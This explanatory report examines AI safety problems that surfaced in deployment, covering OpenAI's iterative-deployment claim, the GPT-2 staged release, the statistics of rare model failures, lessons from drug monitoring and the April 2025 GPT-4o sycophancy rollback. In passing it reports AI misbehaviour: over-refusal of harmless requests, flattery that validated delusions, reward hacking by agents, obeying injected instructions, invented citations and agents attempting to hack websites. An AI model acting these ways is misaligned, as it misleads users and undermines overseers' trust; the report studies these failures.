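# AI safety problems that surfaced through real-world use

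## What does it mean for real-world use to uncover a safety problem?

Deploying an AI model means putting it to work on real tasks after training, whether for the public, selected customers or the developer's own staff. Developers deploy models to make money and to be useful. They often say that deployment also teaches them things about safety that they could not learn otherwise. In their account, people use a system in ways nobody planned for, this reveals faults, and the developer fixes them before a more powerful system arrives. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, calls this policy iterative deployment.

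Six problems make good test cases for the claim. Chatbots flatter or agree with users who need correcting (sycophancy). They follow instructions that attackers have hidden in web pages or emails (indirect prompt injection). They refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (over-refusal), and some users come to rely on them for comfort to a harmful degree (emotional dependence). They have invented court cases, which lawyers then cited to judges. Agents, which are models that act through tools such as a code editor over many steps, have found ways to score well on a task without doing it (reward hacking). All six drew wide attention once people were using the systems, but the word "uncover" tends to obscure the separate question of who knew about them beforehand.

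### How developers train, test and release a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that learns to predict text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes how OpenAI collected 8 million web pages, about 40 gigabytes of text, and trained GPT-2 to predict each next word. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A model at this stage continues whatever passage it receives and has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully or to refuse dangerous ones.

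Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training, which OpenAI described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores for such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. When the scores reflect the preferences of people, or of a second model that imitates those preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The choice and weighting of signals shape how the finished model behaves. A score for what users like only approximates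 what is good for them, and OpenAI conceded that each signal "has its quirks".

Developers then test the model. A pre-release evaluation runs it on a fixed set of prompts or tasks and applies a scoring rule. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the model misbehave before anyone else does. OpenAI's staff also spend time talking to each new version and judge informally whether it seems right. The last check is the A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version while the company compares their ratings and habits with those of users on the old one. Although the A/B test is listed as a pre-launch check, it is already a small deployment because the people in it are ordinary users with real questions.

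Only some of these results, called release criteria, can stop a launch. In the spring of 2025, the evaluations that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for deception and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but it used those tests more to track overall progress than to hold a model back. A developer can thus measure a problem and release the model anyway. After release, users' conversations and tasks (production traffic) provide further evidence, if the developer can see them.

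Whether a developer can see safety problems that arise in use depends on how it releases the model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's website or app, available through an application programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. With an API, other companies' software sends requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can therefore watch for misuse and cut off a customer, which it can't do with a downloadable model. Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to host its model first and release the weights (the file of parameters) later, but Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked after 12 days.

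Three settings matter most for judging what developers can learn from deployment. In internal use, only the developer's staff work with the model, which may be "fully closed" to everyone else. In a private trial, selected outsiders can use it, and in a public release, anyone can. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safeguards for general-purpose AI, recommends widening access in stages, because a developer that finds a fault while few customers have access can update or withdraw the model with little disruption. However, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that a staged release may not reveal every use, and that testers may fear losing their early access if they report something unflattering. It proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access.

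These settings matter to the argument because a lesson from a private trial is stronger evidence for holding private trials than for the need to release the model to the public. For example, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI's July 2026 restatement of the claim, relies on limited internal use that revealed failures earlier tests had missed.

### What OpenAI claimed, and on what evidence

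The first full statement is OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022). In it, the company wrote that deployment had enriched its understanding of safety and misuse "far more than would have been possible through research alone". OpenAI had been offering GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API since June 2020.

OpenAI had studied influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, since 2018. It had built its rules and detection systems around the risks that its own and others' research had led it to expect, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, its model for writing code. It then caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Its two examples, spam promoting dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies, had figured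 less prominently in its early risk assessments.

A footnote to the same text probably contains better evidence. Earlier influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI thought long outputs were the danger and capped the length of GPT-3's text. In a later pilot study of long-form generation, it found that the cap had little effect on policy violations. The company came to think that short posts that amplify misleading content, or draw more people to it, might be the greater risk. The safeguard was based on a specific theory of how harm would happen, and observing real customers provided evidence against that theory.

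The 2022 evidence supports watching real customers under conditions where the developer can intervene, which is a much narrower claim than "release teaches safety". OpenAI itself acknowledged in a note that its lessons applied mostly to developers who release through an API. Very little of the evidence came from an unrestricted public release. GPT-3 began as a private beta, the API kept a waitlist until shortly before the post appeared, and OpenAI worked with a small number of customers when it explored long-form generation. OpenAI was also reporting on itself, and it gave no breakdown of the hundreds of actors, so an outsider cannot tell how common medical spam was compared with political deception. Even a breakdown would cover only the misuse OpenAI detected, and a competent influence operation would try to look like ordinary traffic.

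A year later, the company wrote more bluntly in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that it could not predict all the beneficial uses of its technology or all the abuses. It still saw a need for laboratory testing, and had just spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for that model, lists learning from deployment as one of three aims the company tried to balance, along with reducing risk and enabling good uses.

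In 2025 OpenAI gave a theoretical argument for the policy in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match or outdo people at all mental tasks, to arrive as a sudden jump. In that case, developers could learn little about AGI from today's systems, and it would be sensible to practise by treating those systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI wrote that it had done this with GPT-2. It now expected a continuous series of steadily more useful systems, and on that view developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

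The 2022 and 2025 statements need different kinds of support. The 2022 statement says that real-world use revealed problems that research had not. One can check this case by case, and it could be true even if AI progress came in abrupt jumps. The 2025 statement adds that the lessons carry over to the next model, which depends on progress being continuous. For the Fortune article *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) interviewed Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little.

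### The dispute over GPT-2

The former policy lead in Nolan's title is Miles Brundage, who once headed policy research at OpenAI. He approved of most of the 2025 text but objected to its account of GPT-2. He wrote that the model's release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released it in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that the decision did not depend on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He worried that OpenAI might use the revised history, which treats its caution in 2019 as a mistake based on an outdated theory, to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger from anyone who urges caution now, and keep releasing models until they produce it.

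Brundage, who disputes OpenAI's latest version of the claim, helped write the earlier one. He was among the signatories of the GPT-2 announcement, and his name comes first on the 2022 post. The record mostly supports his account, with a qualification about timing. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full model and released a much smaller one, calling the decision an experiment and promising to discuss it again in six months. It introduced the phrase "staged release" only in a May update, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's stance. From then on, the process looks very much like what Brundage describes. OpenAI released a medium-sized model and gave the two larger ones to outside partners for study. In August, when it released the second largest, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the model it had just released, could still change its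 plan for the largest. It released the full model nine months after the first announcement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, explains the intervals between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew larger.

Brundage has the stronger case on motive. The reasons the February announcement gives for holding the model back concern deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, not a sudden leap to AGI.

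Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, criticized the 2025 text on different grounds. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he accepts iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but rejects the premise that progress is smooth. He sees GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, among others, as plausible jumps, and expects the most important jumps to come later, when safety methods stop working just as failures become more dangerous. He thinks a developer that has learned to trust gradual feedback will then respond too late. He accepts the policy only if the developer uses it partly to find out when to stop. He also suspects that OpenAI deploys mainly for business reasons and that deployment happens, for now, to be justified on safety grounds too.

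Mowshowitz objects to judging the caution over GPT-2 in hindsight. In 2019, he argues, nobody knew what would happen if everyone had the full model, and the caution came to look silly only after nothing happened. He says staged release let OpenAI test the theory while it could still turn the system off. This overstates OpenAI's control, since people could download GPT-2 and the company could not take back a copy. It could only withhold the next, larger version. Mowshowitz himself says that a developer can deploy more boldly if it keeps the model on its own servers, because it then has better options when something goes wrong.

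### Four events behind one word

When a company says that use uncovered a problem, it may mean that nobody had thought of the problem, that nobody had shown it to be possible, that nobody knew how common it was, or that nobody had yet treated it as a reason to delay a product. Each of these has its own date. Four events need separating:

- **Prediction**: somebody publishes the expectation that a problem will arise.
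- **Experimental demonstration**: somebody produces the problem under controlled conditions.
- **Measurement in use**: somebody establishes that it happens, and ideally how often, among real users.
- **Adoption as a release criterion**: a developer gives a test or judgement about the problem the power to stop a launch.

The misuse of language models shows how far apart the dates can be. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it predicted that such models could be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. Demonstrations followed within months. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury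 Institute trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies, including jihadist Islamism and white supremacy, and generated synthetic propaganda for each.

Measurement of real-world use came later. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no actual instances. This was weak evidence that no misuse had occurred, because OpenAI could not observe how people used a model they had downloaded, and the company acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. OpenAI first had traffic to examine with GPT-3, which customers used through its servers, and it found actual spam in that traffic.

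Cornell's results made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model, because people rated its text only slightly more credible than the next largest model's (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72). The experiment informed the decision, but it was not a release criterion in the strict sense, because OpenAI named no score that would have led it to withhold the model.

Spam was on OpenAI's 2019 list, three years before the company wrote that medical spam had not featured prominently in its risk assessments. The possibility that language models could write spam was therefore already known. Real-world use showed that people wanted them to, for which products, and that this deserved more attention than OpenAI had given it. This fits OpenAI's own description of some of the misuse as unanticipated and some as anticipated but more prevalent than expected. Racist role-play is a better candidate for a surprise.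 The 2019 list includes abusive content for posting on social media, which targets other people, but not users acting out racist fantasies with the model. Someone outside OpenAI may still have foreseen this use.

The order of events matters as much as the dates. If a problem was first measured in real-world use, and no one had predicted it or shown it in an experiment, the case supports the strong form of the developers' claim. If an experiment was published years earlier and the developer adopted a release criterion only after a public embarrassment, real-world use pushed the developer to act on what researchers already knew. That pressure may also be valuable, but it is different from knowledge, and a company could have had it without exposing its customers to the problem.

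### When a prediction counts

Theorists and laboratories can easily get too much credit for foresight. People have written so much about what AI might do wrong that a patient search will find an earlier sentence that seems to describe almost any problem. A fair test of whether a problem was foreseen has to exclude most of those sentences.

A prediction counts only if it appeared before the problem did and specified both the mechanism and the conditions. The mechanism is how the fault comes about. For example, a certain reward signal favours agreeable answers, or a model cannot tell its user's instructions from text it happens to read. The conditions are the kind of system, training or user with which the fault should be expected. "People will misuse language models" specifies neither. "Spam" on a list of possible abuses is somewhat better because it identifies a use, but it doesn't indicate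 how capable the model would have to be or who would be motivated to use it that way. The 2019 list also included "other applications we can't yet anticipate", which no event could contradict.

OpenAI's reasoning about long texts passes the test of form because it named a mechanism (length helps the propagandist) and a consequence that followed from it (a cap on length should reduce abuse). The reasoning was still wrong, since the expected reduction did not appear. A count of expert warnings should include failures like this one, because collecting only the warnings that came true, or only the false alarms, would misrepresent how well experts foresee problems.

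Jack Clark, another signatory of the GPT-2 announcement, looked back at it in 2024 in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. According to Willison's post, Clark thought that people can imagine future harms but can't tell when they will happen, at what scale, or how severe they will be, which makes it hard to base policy on them. That is also roughly the difference between predicting a harm and measuring it. Clark made a related point when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, in a comment included in Willison's collection of items tagged "jackclark". He said that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full range of what the model could do, so nobody knew the full range of plausible harms.

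It is hard to tell whether a prediction has failed. By the end of 2019, OpenAI was not aware of any wave of GPT-2 disinformation. The warning may have been wrong, or a few years and a few models too early. The precaution may also have worked, preventing the misuse that would have confirmed the warning. OpenAI's August 2019 update weakens that last explanation, because more than five groups had told the company that they had replicated GPT-2, so holding back the original was never a complete barrier. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported one day after the announcement that academic language researchers had reacted largely, though not exclusively, with hostility, and that some suspected a bid for headlines. Their scepticism was also a prediction and should be judged by the same rules, and the view that GPT-2 was "nothing special" doesn't specify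 a mechanism either.

Hindsight also distorts developers' accounts of what they learned from deployment. A company that lists those lessons will list the problems that surprised it. Problems that its researchers foresaw, tested for and fixed before launch never show up in production, so leaving them out makes real-world use look more instructive than it was. A count of incidents that also recorded which ones somebody had predicted would correct this. In March 2022, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year, which would have supplied part of that record.

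## Why do tests before release miss what users find?

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a safety test for a language model typically contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, while the most popular models answer billions a day. A developer can therefore test carefully, see nothing wrong, and release a model that fails many times a day. More testing of the same kind would only partly help, because test prompts may not resemble what users write, and attackers change their methods when a first attempt fails. Some harms also take weeks to develop, depend on other software, or happen where the developer can't see them.

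### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails in a particular way with probability p in each conversation, independently of the others. The probability of seeing at least one failure in n test conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 100,000 and the developer runs 3,000 tests, the developer has about a 3 percent chance of seeing the failure. If users then have 100 million conversations, about 1,000 of them will contain it. The developer would need roughly 300,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once before release.

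A test with no failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons who read reports of zero complications or had not yet had one themselves. By this rule, 3,000 tests without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Over 100 million conversations, that still allows up to 100,000 failures.

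The true failure rate may be far below this ceiling. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can make a side effect that no trial observed look more common than it is. The guide also applies the rule to subgroups, where the ceiling is much higher. If 100 of the 3,000 test conversations imitate teenagers and none of those fails, the developer can rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent for teenagers.

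Language models add a further source of chance because they normally choose each word partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once can get a harmful one later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small, openly available models 313 harmful requests, with no trick wording. When the models gave one answer per request, always using the most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When they gave 10,000 random answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, which did best, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

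Some of that increase may be scoring error, because an automatic judge marked the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag about 63 percent of the requests even if every answer were safe. Olmo's figure was lower, so the judge probably errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Whatever the judge's error rate, one safe answer is poor evidence that a prompt will always get safe answers.

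### Forecasting a large deployment from a small test

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried to predict rare failures without running millions of tests. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. One query might produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 answers and another once in 50. A test that sampled one answer to each query would probably miss both problems, even though the second query is 200 times as likely to produce dangerous instructions.

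Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries most likely to elicit harmful behavior. A sample of 100 queries should include about one from the riskiest 1 percent, and a sample of 100,000 should include about one from the riskiest 0.001 percent. A test with 1,000 queries is too small to measure that last group, but it can show how quickly the probability of harmful behavior rises between the top 1 percent and the top 0.1 percent. Jones and colleagues extrapolate that trend to rarer queries.

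They do this by converting each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. If the tail of the scores follows a common pattern called the Gumbel distribution, the score at the top 1/n of queries rises by a constant amount each time n grows tenfold, which means −log p is multiplied by the same factor each time. Suppose the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 at the top 1 percent of queries and 1 in 1,000 at the top 0.1 percent. The factor is then 0.75, and the method forecasts about 0.6 percent for the worst of 10,000 queries and 2 percent for the worst of 100,000. In practice, the researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test.

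To check the forecasts, the researchers had a version of Claude trained only to be helpful write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They split the queries into small "test" and large "deployment" sets, and for most experiments measured how likely Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts fell within one order of magnitude of the true risk. For forecasts of the worst query's risk, the figure was 72 percent across all the test sizes, deployment sizes and models they tried. The standard is loose, since a forecast of 1 percent counts as accurate if the truth is anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent. But the method underestimated the risk, the error that gives a developer false confidence, only 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that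 fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The forecasts depend on test queries and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because both sets came from one pool. The simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, far short of the billions of queries a real product receives. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often represent future ones, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may take more capable models into new settings. Their method can forecast only what happens with more queries of the same kind.

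A developer who knows that a rare failure will happen also needs examples of it, to see what goes wrong and to check a fix. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measures how efficiently one can get them. The researchers drew 50 million answers from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to each of 20 prompts that real ChatGPT users had written. They then searched the billion answers for seven easily recognised behaviours, such as swearing or using a Chinese character. For example, the model swore in about 2 of every 100,000 answers when asked whether it is healthy to feel empathy for suffering video game characters. The benchmark has 21 such tasks, in which the probability of the behaviour ranges from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

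Xun and colleagues then tried to make the behaviours more frequent without changing what they looked like, but found no efficient way to do it. Special instructions and direct changes to the model's internal activity took little computation, but their results remained unlike the model's natural failures and improved little after about 100,000 model runs. On one swearing task, a model with altered internal activity produced strings of nonsense with swear words in them, whereas the natural failures were mostly ordinary sentences. Training the model on genuine examples eventually worked better, but finding those examples required generating huge numbers of answers, which such methods are meant to avoid.

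The researchers also tested the methods on two more serious behaviours, one of which was directly encouraging a user to commit suicide. Each behaviour occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to its prompt, and every method did worse than on the main benchmark. Even with an explicit instruction to encourage suicide, the model did so in fewer than 10 percent of answers in every run. The model is tiny by current standards. On larger models, the researchers tested only the methods that need less compute, and the results were also poor.

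### Unfamiliar prompts and attackers who adapt

The rule of three applies only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is of a kind the test designers never thought of, and the model fails in one of every 20 such conversations. Over 100 million conversations, it would fail 5,000 times. The developer could run a million more tests of the original kind without seeing this failure.

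In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues write that most evaluations cover too little and don't represent real use. Models can also generally recognise them as tests, they write, which may change how the models behave. They propose replaying users' past conversations through the unreleased model. A small trial with real users is also closer to actual use, but Jones and colleagues note that it doesn't account for later changes in what people ask.

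A test prompt on the right subject may still miss a problem because of its wording. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The choice of prompts also mattered when Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Their method breaks a rare event into more common steps. If one answer in ten is fairly long, one in ten of those is very long, and one in ten of those is extremely long, then 1 in 1,000 answers is extremely long. The method can require as few as 200 model runs. But the researchers generated their prompts from random numbers, and the estimates varied a great deal with the source of the prompts. They warn against treating the results as the rates users would see.

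Attackers violate the assumption of random sampling because they choose what to send. A request that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly look safe in a test, but an attacker who sends it 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Attackers can also learn from each refusal and reword the request, so their later attempts depend on the model's defences and cannot be covered by a fixed set of prompts written beforehand. The misuse experiments by Jones and colleagues simulated only attackers who do not adapt.

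Red teaming is better suited to this problem because the testers can adapt too, but it doesn't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. Eshra and colleagues explain that automated red teaming concentrates on prompts that already cause failures, so its success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary prompts would cause them. Jones and colleagues add that such a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, or miss those that matter because it covers the wrong prompts.

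### What medicines show about slow effects

Drug regulators have long faced the same problem. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) examined 498 medicines that the European Union approved from 2011 to 2023. Companies had tested each medicine on a median of 1,787 people before approval, excluding medicines for rare diseases. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of those people had could still affect up to about 1 patient in 600. For rare-disease medicines, the median was 333 people, so an unseen side effect could affect up to about 1 in 110.

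Monitoring after approval finds risks that trials missed. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covers 222 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010. Of these, 71 (32 percent) had at least one safety event after approval, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (a prominent safety warning on the drug's label) or an FDA safety communication. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

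The rate was higher among drugs that had received accelerated approval, a faster route to market. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69 percent) that took this route between 2011 and 2020. The 69 percent isn't directly comparable with the 32 percent because it includes new entries under "warnings and precautions", which Downing and colleagues did not count.

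Trials miss side effects for reasons other than size. According to *A Data-Driven Reference Standard for Adverse Drug Reaction (RS-ADR) Signal Assessment*, they have difficulty detecting delayed reactions and the effects of long exposure, and they poorly reflect ordinary practice, where patients take several medicines at once and doctors prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. For long-term medicines that treat non-life-threatening conditions, international guidance recommends studying at least 1,000 people in total, 300 of them for six months and 100 for a year. If a harm takes a year to appear and none of the 100 suffers it, its true rate could still be as high as 3 percent by the rule of three. Bouwman and colleagues found that only 73 percent of long-term medicines, again excluding those for rare diseases, met the one-year recommendation, though the public reports gave no figure for some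 of the others.

Chatbot tests that score single replies or short conversations can't detect changes in a person that take weeks, such as growing reliance on the chatbot for company. Each reply may be acceptable by itself, so testing replies to a million different simulated users wouldn't reveal the change. A developer would have to follow the same people over time, as a drug trial does, and faster computers can't shorten the wait.

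AI developers can run a million test conversations far more easily than a drug company can recruit a million volunteers, so small samples are harder to excuse. Drug regulators also plan for what trials miss. The risk management plans for 82 percent of the European medicines included additional safety monitoring. The figures from Downing and colleagues show when regulators acted on a risk, but not who had predicted it.

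### Outside systems and harm outside the conversation

Like medicines, an agent's tools can be safe separately but harmful in combination. An agent that can read web pages may be harmless until someone also gives it access to an email account. Instructions hidden in a page can then lead it to send out private messages. It is hard to test every combination before release because 20 tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the websites and files they access keep changing.

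*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes tool use as the hardest case for replaying past tasks, because testers may have to reconstruct outside systems that have since changed. An agent's mistakes can also affect people who never chose to use it. Xun and colleagues mention agents that tried to hack government websites in 2026 while doing ordinary data retrieval.

When a chatbot invents a court case, the false statement is in the conversation, but most of the harm happens later, when a lawyer files the citation and a judge looks it up. A developer who reads the transcript may find only a fluent answer and a grateful user. Records of real use don't show what happens in court either, so the developer finds out when a judge, a journalist or the user reports it. Drug regulators collect voluntary reports for this purpose, but *A Data-Driven Reference Standard* calls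 such systems inherently biased. Reports about chatbots are probably biased too, because private misfortunes, unlike court sanctions, often leave no public record.

### Common failures that nobody scores

Rarity explains only some of the problems that users find first. Tests can also miss a common failure because nobody is measuring it. If a model flatters users in one conversation in ten, 30 test conversations have a 96 percent chance of including at least one case. But if the developer scores them only for factual errors and help with weapons, the flattery won't count as a failure. Running 30,000 tests would include about 3,000 cases, and the developer would still not notice them. OpenAI's launch tests missed a common failure in April 2025, when it released a GPT-4o update that was overly agreeable.

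Better sampling would not fix this, because the developer first has to decide that flattery is worth scoring.

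## What happened when OpenAI made GPT-4o too agreeable in April 2025?

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. It finished on Friday and started withdrawing the new version on Monday, after users complained that the chatbot flattered them absurdly and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI later described its mistakes in unusual detail, and employees told reporters more.

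### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI thought the change would be subtle and did not announce it in advance. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), the company said the new version handled memories differently, was better at science and mathematics, and guided conversations more actively towards "productive results". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". By Saturday he had conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for lavishing praise.

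Users soon posted examples. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a Reddit user who proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. When another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, ChatGPT praised their clarity and self-trust. Many users were baiting the model and posting its worst replies, so the screenshots show that it could respond this way but not how often it did. OpenAI wrote that besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

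OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and decided by Sunday, 27 April, that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. A developer can edit these in minutes without retraining the model. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours, reaching free users first and paying users on Tuesday.

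About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from the much longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May.

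### How separate improvements could add up to flattery

OpenAI builds updates to GPT-4o from many small changes to the model's training. Staff test the changes separately, combine the promising ones in a single model and evaluate that model for launch. The April update included several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They were meant to bring in fresher data and make better use of user feedback and memory, which carries over details from a user's earlier conversations.

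One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Using these ratings was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user approval 0.2, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. Suppose one change then raises the weight of user approval to 0.3. The frank answer still wins, by 0.71 to 0.69, and a second change of the same size would be just as harmless by itself.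 But both changes together raise the weight to 0.4, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, so training would push the model towards flattery.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and gave no results from retraining the model with one change removed at a time, the obvious way to check it. It had seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a simpler account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. They write that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. This is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, but it blames one part of the update rather than a combination.

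Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the thumbs data like this before, since it had been collecting the data for a couple of years. But users' tastes had already shaped GPT-4o in another way. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a February 2026 Wall Street Journal article in To Vima, describes how researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on the ones users preferred. The April update therefore probably strengthened an existing pressure to please users.

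Nathan Lambert, a researcher who specializes in this kind of training, infers in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI trained a second model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then optimized GPT-4o too hard against those predictions. He thinks reinforcement learning with several rewards always improves the simplest one first. That is too strong as a general rule, but winning approval may well be easier than giving a correct and useful answer. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer, as users do with the thumbs buttons. Someone who has just described their own business plan, for example, is a poor judge of whether the praise for it is deserved.

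### What each check showed

Before launch, OpenAI tested the changes separately and also tested the combined model in several ways. The separate tests alone could have missed an effect that appeared only in combination.

Testing of the update began with offline evaluations on fixed prompts, which covered mathematics, coding, general usefulness, and the model's performance and personality in chat. The results generally looked good, even on the tests of behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety.

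OpenAI then A/B tested these versions. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. The return rate had become an important measure at the company by then, but a rise could mean either that the model was more helpful or that people enjoyed its praise.

The people whose job was to talk to the model liked it less. OpenAI wrote that some of its expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had found HH off. They report that it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated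 users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though both could be literally true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. Both are also open to doubt, because OpenAI was explaining its own mistake and the reporters relied partly on anonymous employees. If the employees are right, staff had identified the problem before launch, and OpenAI mainly learned from the release how strongly the public would object to it.

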